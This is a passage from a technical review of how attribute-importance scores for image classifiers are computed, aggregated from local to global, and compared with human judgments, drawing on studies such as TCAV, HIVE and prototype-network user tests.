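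### Why blurring weakens edges and shuffling adds them

Blurring an image can weaken its edges as well as its texture, because it averages neighbouring pixels in both. For example, a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 contains one sharp edge. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours changes the row to 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1, which reduces the largest jump between neighbours from 1 to 0.33. The same blur changes a thin bright line with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0, so a feature such as a cat's whisker becomes wider and fainter.

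Fine texture is hard to remove without also blurring edges. A Fourier transform splits an image into coarse and fine waves. Sharp edges contain both kinds and fine texture consists of fine waves, so a filter that weakens all fine waves blurs the edges along with the texture. The bilateral filter preserves edges better, but it still blurs faint contours, such as the outline of a white cat on snow.

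Shuffling has the opposite side effect. It adds straight, sharp borders between unrelated pieces, so dark fur may end up right beside sky. A 6 by 6 grid makes ten cuts across the image. When the control experiment pasted only the lines of a 4 by 4 grid onto intact photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 19% of its accuracy, compared with 45% for the full shuffle.

A rough calculation with Burgert and colleagues' measurements shows how much side effects could matter. The filter removed 48% of the texture but also 20% of the shape, and accuracy fell by 20%. The 6 by 6 shuffle removed 82% of the shape, and accuracy fell by 72%. If the loss grew in proportion to the shape removed, the filter's damage to shape alone would lower accuracy by about 18%. That would leave only 2 or 3 points of the filter's 20% loss for texture, and the network would hardly depend on texture. If mild damage to shape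 has no effect on accuracy, the whole 20% is due to texture. The small loss from the 2 by 2 shuffle suggests that mild damage has fairly little effect, so texture's share is probably between these extremes, but these figures can't determine where.

Colour operations also have side effects, which can differ even between operations with the same name. Zimmerli and colleagues changed contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. If half of a picture has the value 0.2 and half 0.8, a factor of 0.5 changes these values to 0.1 and 0.4. Contrast falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but average brightness also falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so a contrast score from this operation partly measures brightness. Mixing each pixel half and half with the average grey, as in the earlier example, also reduces contrast to 0.15 but leaves average brightness at 0.5.

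### Lost information or unfamiliar pictures

A classifier may fail on an altered picture because the information it needs is gone, or because it was not trained on such pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on damaged photographs classified 63.53% of the damaged test photographs correctly. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the first network failed largely because the pictures were unfamiliar.

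Hooker and colleagues call this procedure remove and retrain, and developed it to test heat maps by removing the pixels that a map marks as important. The same idea applies to attributes. A researcher could train and test a network on blurred photographs, so that a fall in accuracy would reflect the information lost to blurring and not a lack of blurred photographs in the training data.

However, the retrained network is a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and the difference affected the results of their own test on artificial data. Each example consisted of 16 numbers. Four contained information about the class, and all 16 contained the same random noise in different proportions. As they removed the 12 uninformative numbers, the original model's accuracy soon fell, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative numbers began to be removed.

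Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of retraining, and they are right for their purpose, because the 12 numbers contain no information about the class. But a least-squares model gives such numbers weight because they help it subtract the shared noise, so the original model did depend on them. Only the test without retraining detected this. Retraining can therefore hide the kind of dependence that an attribute score should measure.

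*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) discusses the related result that the accuracy attainable after retraining tends to follow the mutual information between the altered pictures and their classes. Mutual information measures how much the pictures reveal about the class, regardless of the model. Retraining on greyscale photographs therefore mainly measures how much colour reveals about the classes, which is a property of the data.

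A compromise is to train the network on both ordinary and altered pictures. Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on colour photographs while also training it to imitate, on greyscale photographs, another network that had learned only from greyscale. Its accuracy fell 5.1 points, from 74.6% in colour to 69.5% in greyscale, while an ordinary ResNet-34's fell 11.5 points. A network trained to imitate a colour-trained network lost 11.8 points, so imitation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

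Training the network with grey photographs removed more than half of the ordinary loss, but unfamiliarity may not account for all of that reduction. The network also became more tolerant of rotated hues, so it had probably learned to depend less on colour in general. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Unfamiliarity distorts comparisons because it affects some attributes more than others. Any large training set probably includes some grey photographs, but shuffled squares hardly ever appear in one. The same ordinary ResNet-34 classified only 10.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly when Kihara and colleagues reduced them to edge drawings. A network trained on edge drawings reached 55.8%, although the settings for drawing the edges may have differed. The ordinary network's low score is therefore poor evidence that contours contain little information.

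It also affects some models more than others. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that as researchers masked random patches of pictures, a ResNet-50 changed its predictions much sooner than a small vision transformer. The effect also depends on training. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on photographs covered with coloured geometric patterns. The networks could then handle new arrangements and rotations of the patterns but not new colours. If two networks were trained on different alterations, their attribute scores may differ for that reason alone.

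Replacing an attribute with a natural alternative instead of a blank can keep altered pictures familiar. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) keeps the object and replaces the background with either one from another photograph or a flat field in the average colour of the training photographs. The photographic background looks more natural but may be evidence for another class. The flat field avoids that problem but looks strange. If both lower the model's output by a similar amount, neither problem is likely to explain the result. The equivalent test for colour would compare greyscale photographs with ones recoloured using other photographs of the same kind of object.

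Colour attacks show how much the choice of replacement matters. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2018 attack by Hosseini and Poovendran that shifts hue and saturation while preserving brightness. It cut CNNs' accuracy to below 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. This is a worst case, because the attack searches for a colour shift that causes a mistake. In Zimmerli and colleagues' own tests, random hue changes caused errors in 8 to 16% of cases for the six models mentioned or closely related ones. Those tests used newer models and different photographs, so the search may not explain the whole difference. But an attribute score based on the most damaging colours would measure something different from one based on average colours.

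### When one attribute can replace another

The scores can mislead even if all the operations work perfectly, because attributes often contain the same evidence. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 for an intact picture, 0.88 without colour, 0.87 without texture and 0.30 without both. Removing one attribute at a time gives a colour score of 0.02 and a texture score of 0.03. Both attributes look unimportant, but removing them together lowers the probability by 0.60.

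Hooker and colleagues describe the same problem with pixels, where accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone. They recommend removing inputs in steps and looking for a sudden drop. Burgert and colleagues removed attributes in pairs but did not use the results to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the combined effect.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 to divide a payoff among players, offers a way to do this. Remove the attributes one after another, record how much the output falls at each step, and average over all possible orders. In the example there are two orders:

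- If colour goes first, the output falls by 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. If it goes after texture, the output falls by 0.87 − 0.30 = 0.57. The average for colour is 0.295.
- If texture goes first, the output falls by 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03. If it goes after colour, the output falls by 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58. The average for texture is 0.305.

The two values add up to 0.60, the full loss. In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ attributes and $v(S)$ the output when only the attributes in $S$ remain. The Shapley value of attribute $i$ is

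$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in $S$ remain after $i$ has gone.

Each of five attributes can be present or absent, which gives $2^5=32$ combinations, including the intact picture. The attributes can be removed in 120 different orders, but all of them use the same 32 outputs. The 5,994 training photographs of birds would require 185,814 altered pictures, compared with 29,970 for single removals. This takes about six times the computing, which is still modest for one network. Testing three strengths of each change as well as the original would require $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations.

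Shapley values can't replace the results of removing one attribute at a time, because very different models can have the same Shapley values. For example, all three of these invented models score 0.90 on the intact picture and have Shapley values of 0.295 for colour and 0.305 for texture.

| Model | Without colour | Without texture | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either attribute is nearly enough | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
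| Each attribute adds its own share | 0.605 | 0.595 | 0.30 |
| Both attributes are needed | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With a greyscale picture, the probability would fall by 0.02, 0.295 and 0.55 for the three models, although someone who knew only the Shapley values would expect them to respond similarly.

Measuring changes in probability rather than class scores can also make attributes look redundant when they aren't. The tomato classifier added the evidence from colour and outline, yet its probability fell by 0.49 when both were removed, while the drops from removing each alone added up to 0.15. In class scores, the two separate drops add up exactly to the joint one, so there is no redundancy. In the present example, if the classifier has two classes, the gap between their scores shrinks by 0.2 without colour, by 0.3 without texture and by 3.0 without both. The redundancy remains in class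 scores, so it isn't just an effect of the softmax.

Full removal also causes a problem for hue and saturation, because removing all saturation leaves a grey picture, which has no hue. Suppose a network uses only the hue of a bird and ignores how vivid it is. Removing hue, saturation or both then lowers the output by the same amount, so the Shapley formula gives half the credit to saturation. Treating the two as a single attribute, colour, avoids this.

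Combining operations also makes the earlier problems worse. Half of the 32 combinations remove three or more attributes, and the resulting pictures look like nothing in the training set. The order of the operations also matters, because shuffling a picture creates new edges, which are softened if the blur comes afterward but stay sharp if it comes first. Shapley values correct for redundancy between attributes, but the correction is only as reliable as the classifier's outputs for these altered pictures.

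### What a comparable score should report

A claim that a model depends more on one attribute than on another should come with:

- the exact operation and setting for each attribute, and whether the setting is fixed or random
- the strength of each change on a scale that doesn't depend on the model, with results at several strengths
- the measured effect of each operation on the other attributes
- a control for unfamiliar pictures, such as a second kind of replacement or a network trained on similar alterations
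- the losses from removing attributes singly and together, in class scores as well as probabilities

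## How local scores become global ones, and when the two disagree

Researchers can combine local scores into a global one in several ways, and the choice can make the same attribute look decisive or irrelevant.

### Five rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a classifier receives 100 photographs, 50 of cardinals and 50 of white egrets at sunset, and we record the probability it assigns to the correct species. Removing hue from a cardinal photograph lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.5, because red helps to identify cardinals. Removing hue from an egret photograph raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, because the sunset had made the bird look pink, like a flamingo. The local scores are 0.4 for every cardinal and −0.4 for every egret.

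The table applies five rules to these scores. For comparison, it includes two other invented cases with the same photographs. In one, removing hue lowers every output by 0.005. In the other, removing hue lowers the output for a single cardinal by 0.5 and leaves the other outputs unchanged.

| Rule | Half fall by 0.4, half rise by 0.4 | All fall by 0.005 | One falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
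| Mean of absolute values | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Mean weighted by original output | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Mean for each class (cardinals, egrets) | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.005, 0.005 | 0.01, 0 |
| Share of images above zero | 50% | 100% | 1% |

The signed mean is 0 in the first case because two large effects cancel out. The mean of absolute values includes both effects but drops their direction. It also includes noise, so if random fluctuations moved every output up or down by 0.02, an attribute with no effect would score 0.02.

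The weighted mean is $(0.9\times0.4-0.5\times0.4)/(0.9+0.5)\approx0.11$. It is positive because the cardinals started with higher outputs and so count for more. Weighting by output will often favor positive scores like this, since an output that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. The similarity-weighted mean for bird prototypes probably has the same tendency. Researchers can also combine weights with absolute values, which would give 0.4 here. *NormLime* (2019) does this with the results of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input.

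The class means separate the two effects only because the effects happen to differ by species. If half the birds of each species had been photographed at sunset, both class means would be 0 too. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) groups cases by their importance scores instead of their class, then averages within each group. This would separate the sunset photographs even if nobody had labelled them. But the method assigns a new case to a group by its similarity to known inputs, and a network doesn't always process similar-looking photographs the same way. The method also compares models fitted with and without each variable, so for an existing classifier it has the same problem as retraining.

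*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) describes a tree that groups cases, with single cases as leaves and one global explanation at the root. A researcher can move down the tree to see where an average stops fitting the cases it covers.

The share of local scores above zero doesn't measure the size of the effects. It is 100% for a change of 0.005 on every image, which hardly matters, and 1% for a change of 0.5 on one image in 100, which could reverse the classifier's decision on that image. The means are the same or nearly the same in both cases, but a histogram of the local scores would show the difference.

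### TCAV, a share of images above zero

The best-known global score for named concepts, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses this last rule. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which alters the activity inside the network rather than the image.

To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then records one layer's activity for both sets. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using this activity. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

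For each zebra photograph $x$, the researcher calculates how steeply the class score $h$ would change if the layer's activity $a(x)$ moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

If the layer had two units, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), $S$ would be 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the researcher repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and tests whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

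In two widely used CNNs, red scored high for fire engines and stripes for zebras. These results are plausible, but what a concept's vector represents depends on the example pictures used to learn it. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first. Similarly, a vector for "red" learned from pictures of red cars may partly represent cars.

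In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) showed that TCAV can also rate an unused attribute as significant. They trained a network to classify red and green bars, like those of Goyal and colleagues, by orientation. Changing a bar's colour altered the output by only 0.0011 on average, yet TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. The network still represented colour, so a small but consistent slope along the colour direction was enough to give most images the same sign.

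### Methods that give both a local and a global score

Schrouff and colleagues replaced the sign with an amount. In the simplest version of their method, they take the layer's activity $a$, subtract some of the concept to get $a'=a-\lambda v$, and calculate

$$h(a)-h(a')$$

where $h$ is now the class probability. This is the familiar before-and-after difference, except that the change happens inside the network. Other versions start from the activity for a white or black image, follow a straight path to the activity for the real one, and add up the part of the change that lies along the concept direction. The global score is the plain mean of the local scores.

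In the bar experiment, colour now scored close to zero. Orientation, the only attribute the network used, scored about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones, so its mean over all the bars would have been near zero. The mean is informative here only if it is calculated separately for each class.

The size of the new score is also informative on photographs. For the class "basketball", the ball, the hoop, the floor and the players' jerseys all had a TCAV score of 1, but the ball had the highest new score, followed by the hoop. The players' gender and skin colour had TCAV scores of 0.85 and 0.91, but their new scores were no different from those of meaningless directions. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network unbiased.

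Global scores depend heavily on the starting point. Schrouff and colleagues compared a network trained to recognise pasted objects with one trained to recognise the background. For the concept "backpack" in the last layer, the two networks' global scores differed by 0.75 when they subtracted the concept, 0.18 when they started from a black image and 0.05 when they started from activity that left the network undecided.

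*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds a map of where the network detects a concept, such as "spotted". It makes this heat map by weighting each channel of a layer by how strongly the channel responds to the concept. It then adds up how much the activity in those channels and places contributes to the class score. In one photograph, a CNN mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

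A global score is the average of the local scores for 200 images of a class. In networks with more than two classes, negative contributions count as 0. For the cardinals and egrets, this rule would turn every −0.4 into 0 and give a mean of 0.2, which would hide that the egrets' hue counted against the correct answer.

De Santis and colleagues tested the method on five networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Depending on the network, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training pictures carried a coloured tag with a letter. When tested on pictures with the wrong tags, networks that had seen more tags in training made more mistakes because of them. The method's scores followed this trend closely. TCAV scores for the objects were very similar in the four networks trained with 0 to 75% of pictures tagged, although these networks relied on the objects to very different degrees.

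Some researchers doubt that averaging local scores gives the right kind of global score. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, object that analysing each image separately ignores what the images of a class have in common. They search for one small pattern that changes the network's answer when they subtract it from every image of the class, and then record which channels become less active. This should find what the network uses throughout a class, but it seems likely to miss an attribute that matters for only a few images.

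### Do local scores help people predict a network's answers?

Schrouff and colleagues also ran a user study with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Each participant looked at 40 pictures from the internet, many of them hard to classify, and said whether they would call each one a zebra and whether they expected the network to do so. All participants received basic information about the network, such as its accuracy and some training pictures.

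One group received no explanation. Another saw global scores for six concepts: animal, stripes, savannah, four legs, horse shape and black-and-white colouring. The last group saw the same global scores plus the local scores for each picture.

| | No explanation | Global only | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| Correct predictions, all pictures | 69% | 65% | 82% |
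| Network agreed with people's label | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| People disagreed on the label | 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Network contradicted people's label | 68% | 68% | 74% |

Global scores alone did not help, and may have hurt slightly (p = 0.03 before correcting for multiple comparisons). Adding local scores improved predictions substantially. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task favours local explanations, because every question concerned one picture and many pictures were unusual. The study is therefore not good evidence that global scores are useless for other purposes.

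The improvement also doesn't show that participants understood which attributes mattered. Removing a concept can only lower the probability of "zebra" greatly if that probability was high, so high local scores partly reveal the network's answer. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network did not call a zebra, all six scores were near zero. A participant could have done well by answering "zebra" whenever the scores were high, without reading the concept names. Showing another group the same scores without the names would have tested this.

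An explanation would be most useful for the 11 pictures where the network disagreed with the label people gave, but the improvement on these pictures was small and not statistically significant.

### Why the average may not fit one image

An attribute can matter a great deal for a class but not for a particular image in which it is hidden. Schrouff and colleagues show this with three hand-picked photographs of zebras at different distances. For the distant zebra, stripes had a low score and the horse concept had a higher one. In the closer photographs, the score for stripes rose and the score for the horse concept fell.

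Other evidence can also mask the attribute's effect. If a clear outline and a grassy background already make the network almost certain of "zebra", removing the stripes hardly lowers the probability, even if the network also uses them in that photograph.

Generalising from one image to the class is just as risky. In the user study, horse shape was important for some zebra photographs but not overall, so anyone who judged the class from one of those photographs would have been wrong. Similarly, we can't infer anything about egrets from a single cardinal's hue score of 0.4. If local scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean score of 16 randomly chosen images has a standard error of 0.1, and reducing that to 0.02 takes 400 images.

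Some local scores already depend on how the model treats other inputs. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that uses one pair of variables when a switch is negative and another pair when it is positive. The usual local Shapley value can credit the second pair even when the switch is negative, because it also averages over cases where the switch is removed and may take either value. Shapley values for attributes could have the same problem if removing one attribute changes which others the network uses.

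### A global score describes a model and a set of images

More images make a mean more precise, but only for the mix of images in the sample. For the same classifier, the signed mean for hue would be 0.32 with 90 cardinals and 10 egrets, and −0.32 with 10 cardinals and 90 egrets.

De Santis and colleagues averaged the score for "pews" only over photographs of church interiors and the score for "steeple" only over exteriors, so that the result wouldn't depend on how often each appears. Suppose pews contribute 0.3 to the output in interiors and nothing in exteriors, and a fifth of the church photographs are interiors. Their average contribution is then 0.3 over interiors and 0.06 over all the church photographs. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one they are looking at.

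In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier, a ResNet-18, with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, and changed nothing else. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Of 123 units inside the network, 60 received very different labels, including one that was "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

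For 32 concepts, the concept activation vectors computed from the two picture collections pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. Some of this difference may be noise, because many directions in a large layer can separate the same pictures. Comparing vectors from two halves of one collection would show how much of it is noise.

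The hockey explanation comes from correlations between concepts and outputs. Scores measured by deliberately changing an image should vary less between image collections, but their average still depends on which images are used. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the training data. For a model already in use, images from the setting where it is used would be more informative.

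### Explanations as logical formulas

In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) combine explanations with "and" and "or" instead of adding up numbers, because an average can't show that either of two attributes is enough on its own.

The program starts with a photograph in which people have marked the objects, blurs everything, and restores objects until the class score is back to at least 95% of its original value. A set of objects counts as an explanation if it reaches this threshold and no smaller part of it does. One photograph can have several explanations, such as "sofa" and "wall and table". Testing every combination would take too long, so the program keeps only the three most promising sets at each step.

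For the global explanation, the program picks the set that explains the most photographs of a class, then the set that explains the most of the rest, and so on. For "bedroom", the first sets are "bed" (26% of photographs), "wall and bed" (25%) and "wall and background" (7%). "Wall and bed" is listed separately from "bed" because it covers other photographs, in which the bed alone was not enough. About 20 such sets covered about 85% of new photographs, at least for streets and bedrooms.

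Vasu and colleagues also built one ordered list of rules for all classes. For a vision transformer, the list matched the network's answers on 75.7% of the scenes and 53.5% of photographs with labelled object parts. They say the first figure corresponds to about 85% of the network's behaviour, because the network is about 90% accurate. But if the list is meant to reproduce the network's answers, including its mistakes, dividing by the network's accuracy is unwarranted and 75.7% is the fairer figure.

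The same approach could work with visual attributes in place of objects. A program could test all 32 combinations of the five attributes. The tomato classifier gave an ordinary tomato a probability of 0.993, which falls to 0.95 with colour alone and 0.88 with outline alone. The explanation is "colour" if the threshold is 95% of the original probability, and "colour or outline" if it is 85%. The second explanation describes the classifier better than any average does. But the formulas contain no "not", so they couldn't express that an egret is easier to recognise when it isn't pink.

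### Choosing a level for the task

Someone auditing a model needs global scores, preferably for each class and with the spread of the underlying local scores. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) notes that local explanations can't validate a whole model, while a simple global one may leave out details vital for validation. Class-level scores can also explain a model's repeated mistakes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to aneurysms that are more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw this said she would want the model to give them less importance for that grade.

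A local score explains a single error better than a global one, and it should cover the wrong class as well as the right one. In the ox photograph, the spots raised the score for "dalmatian", which the ox class's average dependence on texture would not have revealed. The researcher can then blur the spots and check whether the network's answer changes to "ox".

Finding a shortcut that affects few images requires both local and global scores. If one skin photograph in 50 has a coloured patch beside the mole, and removing the patch changes the output by 0.5, the mean change over all photographs is only 0.01. Sorting the photographs by the absolute size of their local scores would bring those with patches to the top, where a researcher could notice what they have in common. The researcher could then average the scores of only the photographs with patches, and add patches to other photographs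 to see whether the effect recurs.

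## How far the scores agree with what people find important

Claims that a classifier, or a score that describes it, agrees with people can mean at least four things:

- **Same losses:** people and the model lose accuracy when the same attribute disappears.
- **Same cue:** they follow the same attribute when two attributes conflict.
- **Same reasons:** the attributes that people name match the ones the model depends on.
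- **Better predictions:** people predict the model's answers better once they have seen the scores.

The table sorts the human studies described earlier by the kind of agreement they tested.

| Kind of agreement | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same losses | Burgert and colleagues | People kept 76% of their accuracy without local shape |
| Same losses | Ge and colleagues | People recognised 16.8% of the colour images in the shape subset |
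| Same cue | Geirhos and colleagues | People followed shape in 95.9% of decisions |
| Same reasons | Alqaraawi and colleagues | With saliency maps, 83.9% of the features people named were ones a map can highlight |
| Same reasons | Pach and colleagues, second study | From pictures alone, people judged colour's influence correctly 49.5% of the time |
| Better predictions | Pach and colleagues, first study | People identified LucidPPN's answer 67.9% of the time |
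| Better predictions | Schrouff and colleagues | With local scores, people predicted 82% of the network's answers |

The user study of DiffEx's edits and Kim and colleagues' check of the conflict images tested whether people can see an attribute, not whether they find it important.

A model can agree with people in one of these ways but not in another. CLIP kept 76% of its accuracy without local shape, the same as people, but on the conflict images a CLIP model followed shape in only about 60% of its decisions. The invented tomato classifier shows how this can happen. Like people, it can do without colour, but it follows colour when the tomato is yellow, which people probably wouldn't do.

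### When colour helps people

To compare a model's colour score with what people find important, we need to know when colour matters to people. *Color diagnosticity in object recognition* (Tanaka and Presnell, 1999) proposed that this depends on colour diagnosticity, which is how strongly people associate an object with a particular colour.

Tanaka and Presnell used two questions to measure colour diagnosticity, which is how well an object's colour helps to identify it. Thirty students saw the names of 48 objects and had ten seconds per object to list three features they could perceive. The students then named each object's typical colour. For a lemon, everyone named yellow, and 90% had also listed it as the first feature. For a chair, 90% named brown, but nobody had listed it first. Tanaka and Presnell classed lemons as high in colour diagnosticity and chairs as low, since brown does little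 to distinguish a chair from a table.

In the next experiment, 45 other students saw two names, then a picture in colour or greyscale, and pressed a key to show which name fitted. The two versions of each picture had nearly the same average brightness. Colour made the students faster for colour-diagnostic objects, such as lemons and fire engines, but not for objects such as lamps and forks. Experiments with other tasks gave the same pattern, and people were also slower when a colour-diagnostic object had the wrong colour. When the researchers degraded the shape but kept the colour, people had less trouble with the colour-diagnostic objects than with the others.

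Later work mostly supports this. *The role of color in object recognition* (Bramão and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found that colour improved recognition by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The improvement was 0.43 for colour-diagnostic objects, which have a strong typical colour, and a marginally significant 0.18 for others. *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, which introduces a set of word–colour associations, also summarises the evidence as showing that colour helps most with colour-diagnostic objects.

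Some experiments don't fit the pattern of colour helping most with colour-diagnostic objects. Biederman and Ju (1988) found no benefit even for objects that three judges had rated as colour-diagnostic, though their list included forks and nails, which Tanaka and Presnell classed as low. *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision* (Wurm, Legge and colleagues, 1993) found that colour made people faster at naming foods, but the size of the gain didn't follow the study's measure of diagnosticity. That study asked how strongly a given colour suggested each of 20 foods, not what came to mind first. *The influence of color information* reports that the benefit also depends on the task. Colour helped with colour-diagnostic objects mainly when people had to match a picture to a category or a name, and with other objects in a task that depended on remembering the object's structure.

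"Bird" has low colour diagnosticity. Only 23% of the students agreed on its typical colour, brown. Yet colour received 58% of the credit when Ge and colleagues' engine classified birds. These results are compatible because the engine had to tell 200 species apart, while the students were thinking of birds in general.

In *The role of color in expert object recognition* (2014), Hagen, Vuong and colleagues gave people a task closer to the engine's. Fifteen bird-watchers and 15 novices saw a name such as "robin", then a photograph, and decided whether the two matched. The photographs showed eight kinds of bird in natural colours, in grey or in wrong colours. The researchers changed the colours in a colour space that separates colour from lightness, which avoids much of the unintended change that HSV would cause.

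Novices were right 92% of the time with natural colours, 86% in grey and 88% with wrong colours. Experts were almost always right, and colour had no significant effect on their accuracy. But natural colours made them faster, even in their fastest answers. In a second experiment, experts had to distinguish closely related species, such as two kinds of warbler, and again did better with natural colours.

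People's reliance on colour varies with the object, their training and how finely they have to classify. It also depends on what the researcher measures, since natural colours made expert bird-watchers faster without significantly changing their accuracy. Classifiers don't slow down on hard pictures as people do, so the closest equivalent to response time might be the gap between the two highest class scores, which can shrink without changing the answer. Comparing that gap with people's response times could show agreement or disagreement that comparing accuracy alone would miss.

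The bird experiment also suggests that people and networks respond differently to wrong colours. Novices did about as well with wrong colours as with none, while LucidPPN did almost 9 points worse with wrong hues than its greyscale branch did. The comparison is rough because the participants knew that some colours would be wrong and had been told to ignore colour, while LucidPPN had no such warning.

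### Similarity and trust in HIVE

Prototype networks are built on the assumption that people can see why two patches match. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption, along with the usefulness of several kinds of explanation, in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, 950 people in all.

The studies covered Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a prototype network built as a decision tree. At each branch, it checks whether the image contains a prototype. Kim, Meister and colleagues mostly used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

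In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. With ProtoPNet they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM the figures were 72.4% and 67.2%. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much of this trust came from the explanations and how much from a general tendency to believe a computer's answer.

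In the main task, participants saw four answers, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's own answer was correct, participants chose it 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also had to identify the network's answer. When the network was wrong, participants with Grad-CAM identified its answer 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, but found the correct species only 26.4% of the time. People may therefore be able to predict a model's answer without being able to correct it.

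Kim, Meister and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated.

For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, with p-values of 0.49 and 0.12. The researchers take this as evidence of a gap between human and model similarity, but the evidence is weak. These correlations and p-values imply only about ten data points, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in magnitude to be significant. The researchers also describe the result as "no significant negative correlation", which suggests that a negative value would have meant agreement, perhaps because they gave the best match rank 1. If so, −0.52 would be a moderate agreement that the sample was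 too small to confirm.

### Predicting the answer without seeing the similarity

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE's design. HIVE covered only two prototype networks and tested them on only one set of photographs. It relied on fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable if people understand the options differently. It grouped the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one matched, although the networks use that information. It also marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the network hardly responded to.

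Their own study covered six prototype networks and three sets of photographs, one of birds, one of cars, and one of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the exact region of strongest response and replaced the ratings with a choice between two pairs of patches, each made up of a prototype and its match. Participants picked the pair whose patches were more alike in concept, or answered "both" or "none".

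People accepted only 40.41% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar, and 42.98% of those from TesNet, the best network. This is better evidence of a gap between the scores and people's judgments than HIVE's ProtoPNet correlations, because it comes from many more comparisons and uses the prototypes that mattered most to each decision.

With ProtoPNet, participants correctly predicted the network's answer 96.01% of the time, even though they rejected most of its reasons.

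The display helps to explain this. Participants saw the ten strongest prototypes, each labelled with its class number and its relative strength as a percentage. If seven of the ten belonged to class 12, they could answer "12" without looking at the bird. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every photograph that the network would have classified differently using only those ten prototypes. Ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of the ProtoPool network's decisions on birds, so showing a person ten would usually misrepresent how it works.

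The task is much harder without the numbers. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed people explanations for the network's two most probable species and asked which one it had predicted. With ProtoPNet, people were right 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The two most probable species often look alike, which probably also made the task harder. Still, the difference between 96% and 51.5% suggests that people in the earlier study relied mostly on the class numbers and strengths.

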